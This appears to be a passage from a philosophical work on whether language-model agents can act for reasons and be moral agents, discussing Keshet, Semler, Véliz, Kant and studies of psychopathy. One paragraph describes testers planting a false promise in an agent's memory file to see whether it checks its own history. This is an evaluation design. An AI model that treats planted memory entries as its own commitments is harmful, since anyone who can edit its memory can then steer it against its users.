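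We can at least test whether a machine behaves as if it had such representations. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was making the mess himself. He stopped searching and straightened the bag in his own trolley. Suppose an agent is investigating why a shared folder keeps losing files, and the records show that "process 14" is deleting them. If the agent works out that it is itself process 14, it should stop deleting files, not just report which process is responsible. Passing this test wouldn't settle which theory is correct, but an agent that regularly failed it could hardly take responsibility for what it does.

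### Keshet's argument against language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a more sweeping argument about transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself in this way, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to see its actions as its own.
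3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have no intrinsic intentionality and can't see their actions as their own.

Keshet concludes that transformers are not morally responsible. The third premise is not needed for this, since the conclusion follows from the other three.

The first premise is plausible. We blame a man for deliberately deceiving someone because he committed himself to doing it and can answer for it, but we don't blame him for what he does during an epileptic seizure. However, these are requirements for responsibility, and agency may require less, since a dog can fetch its ball without committing itself to anything.

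The second premise depends on what "intrinsic" means. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog whether or not anybody interprets it, and it means something to her. Keshet argues that a person who intends to keep a promise must understand what she has committed to and see the commitment as hers. This is reasonable, but "means something to her" could refer to conscious experience or only to how she uses the thought. On the first reading, the premise assumes that commitment requires consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller defend an account of the second kind, on which an internal state represents something if a system uses the state's connection with the world to perform a task. They add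 that learning from feedback, like evolution, can give a state this role.

Keshet supports the fourth premise partly by describing how the models produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the system then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Keshet is right that picking at random isn't choosing, but the model calculates the probabilities first, and they may depend on reasons. Suppose an AI travel agent cancels a flight with a probability of 2 per cent when the passport is valid and 97 per cent when it has expired. Sampling explains its occasional mistakes, but the difference of 95 percentage points is due to the passport. Developers can also switch off the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and it would be odd if this turned something that wasn't an agent into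 one.

Sampling causes more trouble when a decision is close. Suppose we ask a model 20 times whether a woman should take a job abroad, and it says yes 11 times and no 9 times, with a confident argument each time. An early random token may have determined each answer, and the model then argued for what it had written. If so, its argument doesn't explain why it said yes rather than no. People also find reasons for choices that could have gone either way, but with a model, a tester can easily repeat the question and disregard the reasons where the answers are split.

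Keshet's other evidence is the way models learn. A model is trained to predict the next token of a human text, and is always given the real preceding words rather than its own guesses. Keshet argues that this rewards statistical patterns, not truth or understanding. But a training goal doesn't tell us everything a system has learned in order to meet it. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet it has produced some that understand a good deal about the world. Similarly, keeping track of who had the key to the library helps a model predict the last page of a detective story.

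The description is also incomplete. Keshet says that developers do not use sampling during training. But for chatbots and reasoning models, they commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers by sampling and is rewarded for the better ones. We therefore can't infer a lack of self-correction from next-token training alone, though the use of reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the models understand anything.

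Keshet adds that models trained only on text connect words with other words, not with the things those words refer to, and that models which also process images still rely too heavily on text. This is a better argument than the one about sampling, but it applies less to an agent that acts and observes the results. If a language-model agent writes that a file is in a folder and then fails to open it, the agent gets at least a small correction from the world.

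### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its causal role, and that anything with the right internal organisation can have such states. Keshet replies that matching a human's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But most functionalists also care about what happens between the inputs and the outputs. They could deny that a lookup table has beliefs even if it gave the same answers as a person, because nothing inside it plays the role of a belief.

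Keshet also says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern these models. But a complete causal account of a system doesn't rule out explaining what it does by its reasons, as with the household robot whose owner knows its code.

A functionalist still has to show that language models have states with the right role. A man's commitment to repay a loan, for example, should affect his later decisions, survive a change of subject and make him try to put things right if he misses a payment. Keshet's best evidence on this point is that a model may declare in one context that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another. He argues that the model can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding. If that is true of a particular system, a functionalist can agree that it has no commitment about promises. But we have to test the system to find this out, because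 we can't infer it from the fact that the system is a transformer.

### Which part could own a reason?

Before we call the two statements about promises inconsistent, we need to know whether the same agent made both. If they came from separate conversations, they might be more like the opinions of two people who went to the same school. With a language-model agent, at least three things could own a reason: the model's weights, a single conversation, and a larger system with a memory.

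The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, last as long as anyone keeps a copy and shape everything the model writes. But the model may use the same weights to help a landlord evict a tenant in one conversation while helping the tenant stay in another. The weights give both conversations the same general tendencies, much as a shared temperament might, but neither the landlord's case nor the tenant's is a reason that belongs to the weights.

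Within one conversation, a model can adopt a reason, act on it and withdraw it when somebody points out a mistake. This may be enough for it to own a reason for a short time. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller note that an agent can be responsible for what it does now even if it stops existing immediately afterwards. But a model working as a travel agent can't keep a promise it made on Monday to check a customer's visa on Thursday if Thursday's conversation contains no trace of that promise.

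Suppose a system with a memory promises to check a visa on Thursday. If it records the promise and why it made it, it can check the visa on Thursday for that reason. It might even keep the commitment after its developer replaces the model, just as a company can honour a contract after the manager who signed it has left. The commitment would then belong to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

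Memory also makes the system easy to manipulate, because anyone who can edit the file can add a promise the system never made. A tester could add a false note that the agent promised a customer a free upgrade, and leave the real message history where the agent can find it. An agent that honours the note without question treats whatever is in its memory as its own. If it checks the history when it has reason to doubt the note, and rejects the note because it never made the promise, its commitments depend on evidence about what it has done, as Fischer and Ravizza's third condition requires.

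## Is consciousness required?

A language-model agent might keep its promise to check a customer's visa, and truthfully explain why it did, without having any conscious experience. Hooker's criterion allows this, since it requires only that reasons explain the behaviour. Many philosophers think such a system couldn't be a moral agent, and some of their arguments would also count against its being an agent at all.

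Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes two questions. One is whether a being that is never conscious could be a moral agent. The other is whether a moral agent has to be conscious of what it is doing, or why, each time it does something we can praise or blame. If a father forgets to collect his daughter from school, she can fairly blame him even though he wasn't aware that he was neglecting her. This suggests that blame doesn't always require awareness. But it doesn't show that a being without any experience could be to blame, because the father is otherwise conscious.

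### Three arguments for a requirement

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, but never feel sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms already resemble them in some of the work they do, such as selecting job candidates. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

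1. A being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't value anything.
2. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz supports the first premise by saying that the "values" of a machine without feelings would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She supports the second with Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move us to act morally. She also denies that algorithms are autonomous. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the woman's difficulty is not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons.

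Véliz's remarks fit the systems she describes, such as software that found customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by targeting poor people who had clicked on payday loan ads. That software had no way to assess whether preying on them was wrong. But a language-model agent with the same job might drop the plan when somebody pointed out the harm. Véliz could reply that the objection was just another instruction. We would then need to know why the same words give a human a reason but give a machine only an instruction. If the agent responds to the harm however people describe it, and ignores equally forceful but irrelevant objections, it is doing more than following the wording.

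Véliz has an example that avoids this difficulty. A woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. The zombie behaves as a person would, so it would pass any test in which we changed the facts and watched what it did. Her objection must therefore be that recognising some moral reasons requires knowing what pain feels like, which Fischer and Ravizza's definitions do not require.

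Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that moral agents have to answer for what they do, so they must be able to choose their acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong takes four abilities: understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma argues that free choice and moral knowledge both require consciousness. Coeckelbergh (2009) summarises an earlier version of the argument, in which free choice requires conscious deliberation and punishment requires an unpleasant mental state. Himma also thinks it is irrational to praise or censure a being that can't experience states like pride and shame.

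We can describe these four abilities without mentioning experience. For example, a system shows the last two if it notices that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a man's head and concludes that pulling the trigger would be wrong. Himma's minimal condition for free choice, that the agent must directly cause its behaviour, doesn't mention experience either, so he needs a separate argument that deliberation must be conscious.

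His point about praise is more plausible, but people also praise a firefighter who died saving a child and will never feel proud of it. Semler accepts that if we praise people only to make them happy, there is no point in praising a being that can't be happy. But she thinks such a being could still deserve praise for what it did.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots can't replicate human moral judgement. Their main premises are that no set of rules captures morality and that nobody can program moral deliberation without such rules. Semler points out that they don't claim consciousness is necessary, although they suggest that moral judgement may require a certain kind of experience. Two years later, Jenkins and Purves, writing with Brian Talbot, did claim that robots can't act for reasons because they lack consciousness, but Semler objects that they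 don't explain why.

Véliz makes a similar argument about rules. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. It would then refuse to vaccinate children, so she would have to add an exception, and then another whenever the rule failed in a new way. This is a serious problem for a machine that follows a written list of moral rules, but a language model learns to make moral judgements without anyone writing such a list. One could call the trained network an enormous set of rules, but then a complete description of a human brain might be one too. In any case, as Semler says, Véliz's objection is to how people program machines and has little to do with consciousness.

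### Could an agent act and have moral concepts without experience?

Semler imagines engineers asking philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that moral agency requires: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She allows it access consciousness, which means that information is available for uses such as memory and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues investigated something like access consciousness when they studied which internal information a language model can report, but their results don't show whether the model feels anything.

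People often drive without attending to each turn of the wheel, so not every action is conscious. But drivers are conscious beings, so Semler also considers beliefs, desires and intentions, the mental states that usually explain action. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport when she flies to Zurich, although having this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea's desire for a marker to write on the whiteboard needn't feel like anything either, and an intention may be no more than a plan.

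An opponent could reply that Kaitlyn's belief is a belief only because she could bring it to mind consciously. In a being with no conscious thoughts, the same information might be more like an entry in a database. But Dung's criteria for belief, such as being open to revision, also distinguish beliefs from database entries, and they don't include experience.

Desires are harder for Semler to explain. Thea wants the marker in order to write, and wants to write in order to share her knowledge, but presumably she wants something for its own sake. Véliz could say that a being that feels nothing has nothing worth wanting for its own sake. Semler replies that Thea may never reach fulfilment, and certainly doesn't feel fulfilled while she is looking for a marker. Semler prefers a popular view on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. This view needs some restrictions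 to exclude thermostats, but it lets us attribute desires without first settling whether something has feelings. If Véliz is right about desire, however, her argument threatens agency in general, and the household robot couldn't even want to protect its joints.

On Semler's account, having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately and accurately. This may take considerable skill. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. An agent with moral concepts should at least be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most children know that if the teacher allowed it, wearing pyjamas to school would be fine, but hitting a classmate would still be wrong. We could ask a machine similar questions about unfamiliar rules.

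Semler agrees that nobody can have the full concept of pain without having felt pain. But we also have a third-person concept, which we use when we think about other people's pain. A being with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

Raffaele Rodogno disagrees because he thinks grasping the concept of moral wrongness depends on moral emotions. He compares a being without them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light reflected by anything she touches. She can infer a lot about colours, but he thinks she can't fully grasp the connection between blue and feeling calm. Semler replies that the woman can learn this connection from other people, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept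 of red.

Semler is right about the blind woman, but Rodogno's comparison raises another difficulty. The woman depends on sighted people for part of what she knows, and a language model learned the word "pain" from the writing of people who had felt it. It can still have the concept, since most of us also learned about quarks and black holes from others. But we might doubt whether a being that learned the concept of pain only from others understands why pain matters.

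### Moral reasons and moral understanding

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing the morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and adjusting decisions to them. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He notices that the bystander would get hurt, counts this against the quick route, and takes the slow one. People usually notice pain by seeing or hearing it, but they can also learn of it from a message or a medical scan. Semler thinks it doesn't matter how an agent gets this information.

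Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it feels moved by them. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems and act quickly, but denies that they are necessary. People sometimes make moral decisions calmly, and fear or self-interest can mislead them. Suppose a woman made a series of sensible moral decisions, changing her mind whenever the facts required it. If we learned that no feelings had influenced her, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons.

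This is convincing about a single decision, but someone could still think that the woman can decide coolly only because she has felt things in the past. Véliz's zombie has never felt anything. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If a man with this condition steps off a woman's foot because she says it hurts, he has surely responded to her reason. Véliz could accept this too. She doesn't think we have to experience every kind of pain, and points out that people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. The man has presumably been lonely or disappointed, so he has some idea of what it is like for things to go badly.

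The main question is whether moral understanding requires at least minimal conscious experience. Semler takes her account of understanding from Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar but not identical cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feelings, and a tester could check for all of them.

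Semler also argues that our own experience contributes less to moral understanding than we think. Having sometimes been sad doesn't teach a woman what depression is like, and she may annoy a depressed friend by suggesting that it does. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we can understand why it might be wrong to hurt one. Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who says that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than exactly how it felt.

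These examples all involve conscious people, and Semler admits that her conclusion about beings with no experience is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents have to explain both why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand why causing it is wrong, and why having felt some pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly.

An opponent could reasonably answer the first. If we ask a zombie why hurting people is wrong, it can say that pain is bad. If we ask why pain is bad, it can say that people in pain want it to stop. But people also want traffic jams to stop. Anyone who has had a toothache knows something about why pain is worse, and the zombie can only take this on trust. The zombie would be rather like Eleanor, who believed eating meat was wrong because a friend had told her so.

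The second is harder to answer. Someone who has never felt pain could still understand why it is unfair to pay two people differently for the same work, or why a promise to check a visa on Thursday rules out spending Thursday on something else. At most, a being without experience would have a poor understanding of the part of morality that concerns suffering. That part is large, and a poor understanding of it is a good reason not to put such a being in charge of a hospital ward. But this doesn't show that the being can't act for any moral reason, and it has no bearing on whether the being can act for other reasons, such as the fact that a shopkeeper has lost her lease.

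### Motivation and the "true sense" of moral agency

A being might understand morality perfectly and still not care about it. Véliz thinks that we are moved to act by imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause when deciding what to do. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and accept that they sometimes do things because they are right or for somebody else's sake. She adds that a being without conscious experience could also want others' lives to go well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

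Semler's first reply isn't enough. A mother who gets up at three in the morning to comfort her baby isn't doing it for her own pleasure, but a feeling may still move her to get up. So we can reject the theory that everyone is selfish and still think that moral motivation depends on feelings. Semler's second reply is better, but it depends on her view that a desire is a state with a certain role in producing action. Véliz could accept that a machine has states with this role and still deny that it cares about anybody.

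Semler also considers the objection that her robot is not truly a moral agent because only conscious intentional actions count as exercises of moral agency. She answers that anyone who makes this objection would have to explain why, and might also have to exclude much of what people do without thinking, such as holding a door open out of habit. But an opponent can use her own distinction between being an agent and performing a particular act to reply that a moral agent has to be a conscious being without having to be conscious of everything it does.

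Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who say that consciousness is required. She accepts that her argument won't convince philosophers such as Strawson, who base responsibility on emotions. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. These positions are compatible, since Semler's is about what moral agency requires and Véliz's is about whether algorithms are sentient. Someone could agree with both and conclude that present AI systems probably feel nothing, but that this alone doesn't prevent them from being moral agents.

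### Companies as a precedent

Many philosophers already accept one kind of agent that isn't conscious. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations such as companies can be agents in their own right. One of their reasons is that a group's decision may differ from what most of its members would choose. Suppose a company's policy is to recall a product if it is dangerous and a recall would reach most of the people who bought it. Three directors disagree about a heater:

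| Director | Is it dangerous? | Would a recall reach most owners? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beatrice | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two reasons and then apply the policy, the company will recall the heater, although most of them think it shouldn't. The company recalls it because it is dangerous and a recall would work, but only Amir accepts both claims, so it is natural to attribute those reasons to the company. Yet hardly anyone thinks the company has any experiences beyond those of its directors.

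Unlike a machine, a company has conscious members. Semler mentions this and doesn't rest her argument on companies. Conscious people noticed that the heater was dangerous and carried out the recall. So the example suggests that something can act for a reason without being conscious itself, but it doesn't show that this can happen when nobody involved is conscious. A language model learned from text that conscious people wrote, but it has no conscious members.

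The company could replace its directors one at a time with programs that judge danger and recalls just as well. After the last replacement, it would still recall dangerous products and give the same explanations. Someone who thinks it would no longer act for reasons has to say what Carl, the last director to leave, had been contributing. Véliz could answer that Carl knew what it was like to be burned. It is plausible to want that knowledge in someone who makes decisions about heaters, but less plausible that the company needs a director with feelings to withdraw a faulty calculator for a reason.

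Companies are also a problem for Himma's view of punishment, because courts fine them even though a company can't feel shame. Himma could reply that a fine works only because it hurts shareholders and managers, and that fining a robot would hurt nobody. Véliz similarly thinks that locking a robot in a cell would merely look like punishment, because only a being that values its freedom can suffer from losing it.

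### Acting wrongly and acting responsibly

Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), separates the ability to do wrong from the ability to be responsible for it, and does not list consciousness as a requirement for either. A deontic moral agent, whose actions can be morally right or wrong, must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. A responsible moral agent, which can also deserve blame, must be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding as well.

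A lion that kills a gazelle does nothing wrong, because it has no concept of wrongness. A girl who punches a classmate does act wrongly, even if she is too young to be fully responsible. Semler thinks the same may be true of psychopaths, if they know which acts are wrong but don't appreciate the reasons against them. Adults who are normally responsible can also act wrongly without being responsible for it. In one of her examples, somebody forces a man to steal a colleague's dog, which is wrong even though we wouldn't hold him responsible.

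One objection is that children are simply less responsible than adults. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but that it makes no sense to call someone partly open to moral evaluation. This answer isn't entirely convincing, because there may be no exact age at which a child's punches start to be wrong, but the distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary.

Semler requires moral understanding for responsibility but not for moral agency, which allows a possible compromise about machines. The best argument for requiring consciousness concerns moral understanding, so someone who accepts it could still allow that a machine without experience might do wrong without being responsible for it. Véliz would reject this compromise because she thinks that identifying somebody as a moral agent already means holding her responsible.

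The distinction also helps explain the worry about responsibility gaps, which arise when nobody is fully responsible for a wrong that a responsible person would have been to blame for. If a council put a giraffe in charge of its safe and the giraffe wandered off with the money, the giraffe would have done nothing wrong, but whoever appointed it would have. If the council let a child distribute welfare payments and she gave the most to her friends, she would have acted wrongly without being fully responsible. Semler says the people who put her in charge would be responsible for that decision, but perhaps nobody would be fully responsible for the unfair payments. A machine with moral concepts but little moral understanding would create the same problem.

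Véliz is especially concerned about cases like this. She warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That risk is a good reason to keep investigating those people, but it is not evidence about whether the machine is a moral agent. More than one agent can also be to blame. If a manager knowingly puts a thief in charge of the till, we can blame both of them.

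In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, Semler concludes that existing AI systems don't even act intentionally, because they have no mental states, and that they have only minimal moral competence. Her argument that machines could be moral agents without consciousness is therefore about possible systems, and we have to test each new system for the capacities she describes.

### Agents that are not patients

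Paul Formosa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a future AI system might be a moral agent without being a moral patient, a being whose own interests count morally. Philosophers have usually assumed that all moral agents are also moral patients. Formosa and colleagues argue that a system could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness, but couldn't be a moral patient without it. If both claims are true, such a system could wrong us even though we couldn't wrong it.

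The second claim is plausible if moral patients are beings that can be better or worse off, and if only conscious beings can be better or worse off. But a being may also count morally because it is autonomous. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen discusses a distinction between a morality of humanity, which protects beings that have a welfare, and a morality of respect, which protects autonomous beings. He argues that there could be individuals whom only the morality of respect protects. Suppose a robot without experience has decided to visit its mechanic, and its owner locks the door as a joke. The robot doesn't suffer, but if Mogensen is right, the owner might still wrong it by overriding its decision.

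This would support Hooker's view that we owe some duties to machines simply because they are agents. It would also mean that a machine's lack of feelings doesn't settle how we may treat it. But someone who finds it absurd that we could wrong a being that feels nothing may instead doubt that such a being could be autonomous in the sense that deserves respect.

### Judging a system when nobody knows whether it is conscious

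Nobody can currently prove whether an AI system is conscious. Asking the system doesn't help much, because developers can train a model to claim or deny having experiences, and its training data includes many descriptions of human experience. Passing a test for responsiveness to reasons doesn't prove that a system is conscious either, because, as Semler argues, it might respond to reasons without having any experiences.

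Suppose a housing charity uses a language-model agent to decide which families get its empty flats, and asks an evaluator to judge whether the system is an agent. She can still test whether the system's decisions follow the relevant facts and whether its explanations are faithful. If it does well, she can report good evidence that it acts for reasons, while noting that someone who thinks desires require feelings would disagree. She should be more cautious about calling it morally responsible, and can hold the charity responsible for the system's decisions in the meantime.

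To estimate how likely it is that the system is a moral agent, she has to combine two uncertainties. Suppose she is sure that it has everything else moral agency requires, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that consciousness is also required and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that the system is conscious. It fails to be a moral agent only if consciousness is required and it isn't conscious, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. She should therefore be 55 per cent confident that it is a moral agent. If new evidence doubled the chance that it is conscious to 20 per cent, her confidence would rise only to 60 per cent. If Semler's arguments instead halved the chance that consciousness is required, her confidence would rise to 77.5 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the example shows that she can make progress without being able to detect consciousness.

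The charity also has to decide whether to give the system the job, and the system's moral agency doesn't settle this. Semler argues in her thesis that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to systems that can't act, even if their decisions are accurate, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. She also thinks moral agents without consciousness might be unsuitable for certain roles. If we don't want such a machine to sentence criminals, for example, we have to explain why a judge should be conscious. One answer is that a man facing ten years in prison is entitled to a judge who knows what it is like to lose something, even if the machine would give him the same sentence.

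## Are emotion, need and a body required?

Hooker and Kim say that an autonomous machine needs only "the formal properties of agency", not human traits such as sympathy and curiosity. They still allow feelings to play a part in reasons. Their driver who avoids the bridge takes his own nervousness into account, just as he does the traffic. A self-driving taxi that felt nothing could take a similar fact into account and choose a longer route because its passenger is afraid of the bridge.

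Some critics argue that only a feeling can show an agent that it ought to do something, or that an agent without feelings can't understand what "wrong" means. Others argue that a being has no reasons of its own unless it has needs, and perhaps a living body.

### Moral feeling in Kant

Kant's ethics seems unlikely to support these critics. Neely (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, thinks it suits machines particularly well because it applies to all rational beings and depends only on rationality. A machine could therefore be a Kantian agent whether or not it could feel.

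In Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection of essays, Dieter Schönecker argues the opposite. He accepts that a computer might work out what Kant's ethics tells us to do, for example by checking whether everyone could act on a certain plan. But he thinks it couldn't recognise that it *ought* to do it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beings like us, who are often tempted to do otherwise, experience the moral law as a command.
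2. We recognise that this command binds us through a feeling, which Kant calls respect.
3. Computers have no feelings.
4. Therefore, a computer can't recognise that the moral law binds it, and so it has no practical reason, the power to know and will what is good.

Suppose a woman finds a wallet with £200 in it. She can work out by reasoning that keeping it would be wrong. According to Schönecker, she knows that morality binds her because she also feels that she has to give the wallet back, whether she wants to or not. The feeling doesn't make it wrong to keep the wallet. Kant later listed four moral feelings: pleasure or displeasure at our own conduct, conscience, love of other people, and respect for ourselves. He thought we can't have a duty to acquire them, because the idea of duty would make no sense to someone who didn't already have them.

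Schönecker supports the third premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, a complete physical description leaves out experience. But a description of Mary's own brain would leave it out too, so the thought experiment can't show that people have feelings and computers don't. Schönecker admits that if minds evolved out of matter, one could conceivably arise in a computer. But he thinks computers are so primitive compared with living things that we have no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This was already a poor comparison in 2022, when the largest neural networks had hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, although complexity doesn't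 prove that something has feelings.

The second premise may not apply to computers, even if they have no feelings. Schönecker limits it to "the typical (human) moral subject", and Kant also describes a holy will, such as God's, which needs no commands because it has no desires that conflict with what is right. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that we can't attribute respect for the law to a supreme being, or to any being without sensibility. So respect is how beings with competing desires recognise the moral law, and it is not part of practical reason as such.

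Schönecker sees this problem and replies that a holy being at least has a will, whereas a computer has none because its states aren't about anything. He admits it is hard to explain how a holy being could act for the sake of the law without feelings. His argument now depends on whether a machine's states can be about things, not on whether it has feelings.

Kant gave examples of nonhuman rational beings besides God. In his *Anthropology* (1798), he imagined rational creatures on another planet who could think only out loud.

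### Machines with conflicting aims

In the same collection, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker argue that a robot wouldn't be like a holy will, because its rules can conflict. A self-driving car, for example, may have to protect human life and keep its passengers comfortable. They say that if a robot can go against practical reason, it must have "some way for the moral law to bind" it, as humans do.

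They are right about this, but the "way" needn't be a feeling. In humans, respect keeps self-interest in check. A machine would need something that put moral considerations ahead of its other aims when they conflicted, and that led it to correct itself when it failed. A tester could check for this by running trials in which protecting a cyclist makes the car's passengers increasingly uncomfortable. If the car protects the cyclist only when this causes its passengers no discomfort, it lacks the required mechanism.

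Benossi and Bernecker regard autonomy as the main obstacle. They think we are autonomous because we make the moral law valid for ourselves, and that robots seem unable to do this. Kant does make autonomy a condition of all rational agency, so this objection would exclude machines even if feelings didn't matter. But they give little reason to believe robots can't make the law valid for themselves. They say a robot's laws, whether programmed or learned, would ultimately come from an "alien hand". This is a form of the designer objection, and it doesn't show that a robot couldn't accept a rule because it understood the reason for it.

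### Duty and happiness

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that performing a duty involves both freedom of the will and happiness. They use Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges children the same price as everyone else. If he does this only because it is good for business, he acts in accordance with duty but not *from* duty. They think a machine is always like this shopkeeper, because its programmers choose its rules to make users happy.

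In Kant's terms, such rules are hypothetical imperatives, which apply only if we want something, whereas a categorical imperative applies whatever we want. Manna and Nath argue that the categorical imperative would become hypothetical if programmers encoded it, because machines follow "if-then" rules to achieve goals. But they confuse two uses of "if". "If you want to stay dry, take an umbrella" depends on what you want, but "If a child is drowning, pull her out" depends only on the situation, so it can be categorical. Hooker and Kim's action plans also have an if-part, and they can express either kind of imperative.

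This argument involves both the happiness of the machine's users, which its rules serve, and the happiness of Kant's shopkeeper, which tempts him. Manna and Nath connect duty with happiness because humans tend to treat happiness as an end. Kant goes somewhat further, saying that every rational but *finite* being necessarily wants to be happy because it has needs. This could include his creatures on another planet, but not every possible rational being. Manna and Nath themselves quote his statement that the principle of morality is "not limited to human beings only".

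A robot shopkeeper with no interest in profit would have no temptation to overcharge a child. We might admire it less than a poor man who charged the fair price. But it could still charge that price because it was fair, and a tester could check this by seeing whether it stayed honest when cheating would please its owner.

Manna and Nath's other condition, freedom of the will, does apply to every rational agent on Kant's account. They argue that machines can't meet it because programs are deterministic and can't go beyond their commands. Hooker and Kim answer the first point with the dual standpoint. The second point is less true of a system that learns than of one that follows a written list of commands.

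### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Rodogno argues, without relying on Kant, that nobody can fully grasp the concept of wrongness without moral emotions, just as the blind woman in his example can't fully grasp colours. We might add that someone who understands why cruelty is wrong feels guilty about their own cruelty and indignant about other people's. A being without these reactions might still use the word "wrong" correctly without fully grasping what it means. Rodogno limits his conclusion to present-day robots and allows that future ones might be full moral agents.

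If he is right, people who feel little guilt or sympathy might have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 by comparing ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He told them stories about children who broke moral rules (by hitting another child, for example) or conventions (by talking in class, for example). He asked whether the act would have been all right if the teacher had allowed it. The other patients generally treated the two kinds of rule differently, but most of the psychopaths didn't. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when they explained why an act was wrong.

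Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions. Instead they treated conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking one would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. He suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules because they hoped to be released. He may well be right, but that weakens the evidence that they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart, since a man who wants to make a good impression may call everything wrong even if he understands the difference.

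Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this problem in a larger 2012 study. They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to decide which acts would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. They told the prisoners that half the acts were of this kind, so nobody could do well by calling everything wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict his performance, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

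Rodogno could reply that someone can sort acts correctly without fully grasping wrongness. But he would then need some other way to show what psychopaths fail to understand. They may understand morality well enough but not care about it. Either way, they are agents. A con man who spends months winning a widow's trust acts for reasons, even if he never feels guilt. Similarly, Benossi and Bernecker argue that psychopaths may be responsible for what they do despite their abnormal emotions, while babies have normal emotions but aren't responsible for anything.

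Anyone testing a chatbot faces the same problem as Blair, because developers train chatbots to make a good impression. Suppose a tester invents 16 rules for an imaginary office, since the chatbot has probably read about the standard examples. Eight are moral, such as a rule against blaming a colleague for your own mistake, and eight are conventions, such as a rule about the colour of folders. She tells the chatbot that there are eight of each and asks it to sort them. If it picked eight at random as the moral ones, it would have a 1 in 12,870 chance of getting them all right. A perfect score would not show that it cared about the moral rules, so she would also have to see whether it followed them.

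### Autism and concern for reasons

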